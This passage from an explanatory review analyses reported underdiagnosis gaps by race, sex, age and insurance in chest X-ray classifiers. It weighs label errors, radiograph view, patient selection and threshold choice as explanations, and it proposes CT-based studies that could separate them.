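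The AUROC result of "0 of 117" is weaker than it looks. In a typical MIMIC-CXR comparison, the gap had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models, and the median observed gap was 0.06. In a separate check, Lotfinia and colleagues added noise to one group's scores, which produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042. Their test detected the change only 25% of the time. They accept that a difference may exist even when the test finds it non-significant.

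A gap between racial groups can also be misleading when the groups come from different hospitals. When the researchers pooled the hospitals' data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so the pooled comparison partly measured differences between hospitals.

Changing the network made little difference to the median race gap in false positive rates within hospitals, which was 9.2 percentage points for the public networks, 9.6 for networks pretrained on racially balanced data and 9.3 for a network with random weights. The gap therefore does not depend on what a network learned in pretraining. It could still come from the images or from the labels used to train the final classifier.

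Age explains much of the insurance gap. Within hospitals, 116 models had a significant gap in false positive rates between insurance groups, but only 18 did once the researchers compared patients in the same age band. Age had a different pattern from race. In 64 models, the AUROC differed significantly between age bands. These models ranked patients of some ages less well, which a new threshold could not correct.

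### Radiograph view and its thresholds

Radiographers tend to X-ray the sickest patients from front to back, a view that makes the heart look larger. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter (2024) found that view was a major reason a model could recognise race. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

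In an invented example, a model that uses the same threshold for every X-ray misses 30% of disease on standing (back-to-front) X-rays and 10% on front-to-back ones. If 60% of ill patients in one group and 40% in another have standing X-rays, the model misses 22% of disease in the first group and 18% in the second. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model misses 20% of disease on both, removes the gap but causes more false alarms on standing X-rays.

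View-specific thresholds avoid most of the problems that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw in group-specific ones, because there are only a few views, each has many patients, and nobody has to ask about a patient's race.

View is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same hospital with the same view, the race gap in false positive rates was still significant in 102 of the 117 models. When they also compared patients within the same age band, the number fell to 88. Some of the remaining gap may still reflect age or severity, because the age bands were wide (40 to 59, for example) and patients with the same view can differ greatly in how ill they are. Comparing patients with the same view can also create new associations, because view is a collider.

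### Evidence about the labels

Labelling software makes more mistakes for some age groups than for others, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. Researchers tested four programs against annotations by three radiologists. The two most accurate programs agreed with the radiologists on about 92% of labels in a sample of 692 MIMIC-CXR cases balanced by age, sex and race. This supports an arrow from age to label, but does not show how much of the underdiagnosis gap the errors explain.

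Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained without such labels by matching X-rays with the text of their reports. In MIMIC-CXR, it still underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more than others. CheXzero cannot have learned this pattern from errors in extracting labels from reports, but it could have learned it from radiologists' omissions in the reports themselves.

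They also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images labelled by radiologists instead of software. For all three findings in the main comparison, including effusion, the model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. Because the radiologists read the same images, this is some evidence that difficult cases alone don't explain the model's gaps. But a radiologist may use a different threshold from the model, and judging the model by radiologists' labels could hide errors that radiologists share.

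The sample is also small. About 5% of CheXpert images are of Black patients, so the 666 images probably include only a few dozen from this group. The reported p-values are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for so few images. They probably come from comparing 1,000 resamples as if each were a new observation.

No study described here compares the original labels with a test that does not rely on the X-ray, so we do not know how often doctors themselves underdiagnosed patients in these collections.

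### Who entered the collections

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues assumed that their data represented the patients at each hospital. But for MIMIC-CXR, they had race and insurance data only for patients admitted to intensive care, so their comparisons by race and insurance left out around 100,000 X-rays from people who had visited only the emergency department. If doctors admit patients from different groups at different stages of illness, underdiagnosis rates can differ between groups among admitted patients even if they don't differ among all the hospital's patients.

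The reversed pattern in ChestX-ray14 also fits this explanation, because its hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying. But that collection also used different labelling software, covered fewer of the same diseases and had few patients over 80. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant sex gap in false positive rates in none of 54 models on ChestX-ray14, but in 46 of 54 on the Spanish collection PadChest. Gaps vary between hospitals, but without records of the people who were never referred or admitted, we cannot tell how much of the variation comes from selection.

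### Why a threshold gap fits several graphs

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a race or sex gap is "first a question of the decision threshold". This conclusion locates the gap but doesn't identify its cause. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and each patient's X-ray shows a clear sign of disease, a faint sign or no sign. Each patient's group can also be identified from the X-ray. The model classifies a patient as ill if the patient's disease score is above 50%.

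| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sign, recorded ill | 280 of 280 | 280 of 280 |
| Faint sign, recorded ill | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| No sign, recorded ill | 0 of 520 | 0 of 520 |
| Model's disease score for a faint sign | 60% | 40% |
| Underdiagnosis | 0 of 400 (0%) | 80 of 360 (22%) |
| Overdiagnosis | 80 of 600 (13%) | 0 of 640 (0%) |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups but underdiagnoses only group 2. Bernhardt and colleagues asked how a model could learn underdiagnosis from the same labels that an auditor then uses to detect it, and this example gives an answer. When an image is ambiguous, a perfectly fitted model predicts the label that is most common for such images in the patient's group. If that label is negative, the model misses the patients whose recorded label is positive.

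Each of the five graphs can account for the faint signs in group 2:

- The disease may really be rarer in this group, so that 120 of the 200 faint signs are harmless.
- Doctors may have overlooked 40 cases, in which case 120 of the 200 patients are ill and the true underdiagnosis rate is 120 of 400, or 30%.
- Group 2 may be younger, and faint signs may mean less in young people.
- More of its healthy patients may have had front-to-back X-rays that made their hearts look enlarged.
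- Doctors may have X-rayed healthy people with faint signs more readily in group 2 than in group 1.

Lowering the threshold for group 2 to 35% would eliminate underdiagnosis under all five explanations, but the false alarm rate would depend on which explanation is true. If the labels are correct, the model would give false alarms to 120 of 640 healthy patients, or 19%. If doctors overlooked 40 cases, only 80 of those alarms would be false, a rate of 13%, the same as in group 1. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would help patients.

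### Data that would separate the explanations

A patient's disease appears on an X-ray, a radiologist describes it in a report, and software turns the report into a label. Errors can enter at each stage, so researchers need a different check for each one.

Rereading a sample of the reports would reveal the software's errors. To find disease that the original radiologists overlooked, other radiologists could reread the images without seeing the report, the model's score or the patient's recorded race. Neither check would find disease that is invisible on an X-ray or that all radiologists tend to miss. A CT scan could reveal some of this disease because it shows the chest in much more detail.

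In the example, CT scans of 100 randomly chosen patients from group 2 with faint signs would find disease in about 60 if doctors had overlooked a third of the cases, and in about 40 if the labels were right. Chance would usually shift either number by around five, so the two results would be easy to tell apart. Existing CT scans could not replace a random sample, because doctors tend to order them for patients they already suspect of being ill, and that suspicion may depend on the group. Extra CT scans expose patients to radiation, which limits how many a study could justify.

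If CT confirmed the labels, researchers would need other data to distinguish between the remaining explanations. X-raying the same patients in both views would show how much the view changes the model's score. Measuring the size of each abnormality on CT would let researchers compare patients of the same age with equally advanced disease. To study selection, they would need the reason for each X-ray and, ideally, X-rays of a random sample of people whom doctors would not normally refer.

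### Where each side stands

The gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported is real for a hospital that uses one threshold. The critics reproduced the race gap on the same collections, and Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with a different kind of model. A Black patient recorded as ill in MIMIC-CXR had a 25% chance of being called healthy, and statistically matching the test set does not change that patient's risk.

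The stronger claim, that the models amplify doctors' underdiagnosis, remains unproven. It holds only if the biased-label graph is correct, and no one has measured the overlooked disease that this graph implies. The claim now looks doubtful for Medicaid patients, because age accounts for much of the difference between insurance groups in the 2026 data.

Bernhardt and colleagues were right that the cause of the error rates could not be identified from the rates alone, and later studies have not solved that problem. Mukherjee and colleagues' concern about confounding is also well supported, since age and the mix of diseases explain much of the race gap for "no finding". But these explanations do not account for the effusion gap, or for the race gaps in false positive rates that persisted within hospital, view and age band. The critics never claimed that the models were fair. Two of them later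 examined a large pretrained network for the same kind of bias in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Sutariya and Petersen report that racial differences in that network's internal features were more pronounced than in a model trained for a single disease.
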